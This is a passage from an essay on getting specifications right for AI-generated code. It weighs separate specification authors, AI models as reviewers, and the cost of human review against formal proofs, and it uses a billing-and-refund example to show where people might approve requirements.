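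This supports having a separate author write the specification, one who sees the request but not the new code. Philipp's system goes further and freezes the specification before the agents start work. The separation is harder to keep for changes to old software, where the existing code may be the only record of what the program should do.

The separate author could be another AI model. The five models that agreed about the smallest number in a list show that this can be useful. But models can also share a misunderstanding. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), a study of AI-written specifications for interactive charts and similar tools, concludes that models are good at flagging suspect specifications for people to review but unreliable as final judges.

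Human review finds faults that proofs miss. For *AuXSpec* (2026), people reviewed 300 programming problems with formal specifications, and 14 of the specifications turned out to be faulty. Only the reviewers found the fault in nine of them. In those nine cases, a valid proof already showed that a runnable version of the specification matched the formal one, but both versions were wrong in the same way. Attempts at proof found two faults that the reviewers had missed, so it is worth doing both.

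None of these studies measured what separate authors and human review would cost a company. Imperial College London's essay on specifications suggests each line of a specification probably takes more thought than a line of code. In Kaufman and colleagues' study, people took 45 to 60 minutes to review ten assertions and answer the survey questions. At about five minutes each, a thousand assertions would take more than 80 hours, and the reviewer would still approve about half of the wrong ones. A second reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reduce that to about a quarter, but would double the cost.

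People therefore have to choose what to review. Clarify's users check one short rule and answer a few questions about particular cases, so they need to trust GPT-4 very little. At the other extreme, a company might let one agent specify, write and verify its whole billing system, while its staff read only the final verdict. The company would then rely on the agent almost as much as if there were no proof. A reasonable compromise is for a person to approve the requirements where a mistake would be expensive or permanent, such as who can issue large refunds, and to leave the layout of the invoices to the agent.

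Even a careful reviewer can approve or correct only the cases that someone thinks to raise. In the refund example, Krentsel and colleagues' assurance–revision loop would add the missing rule only after the first large payment had gone out.
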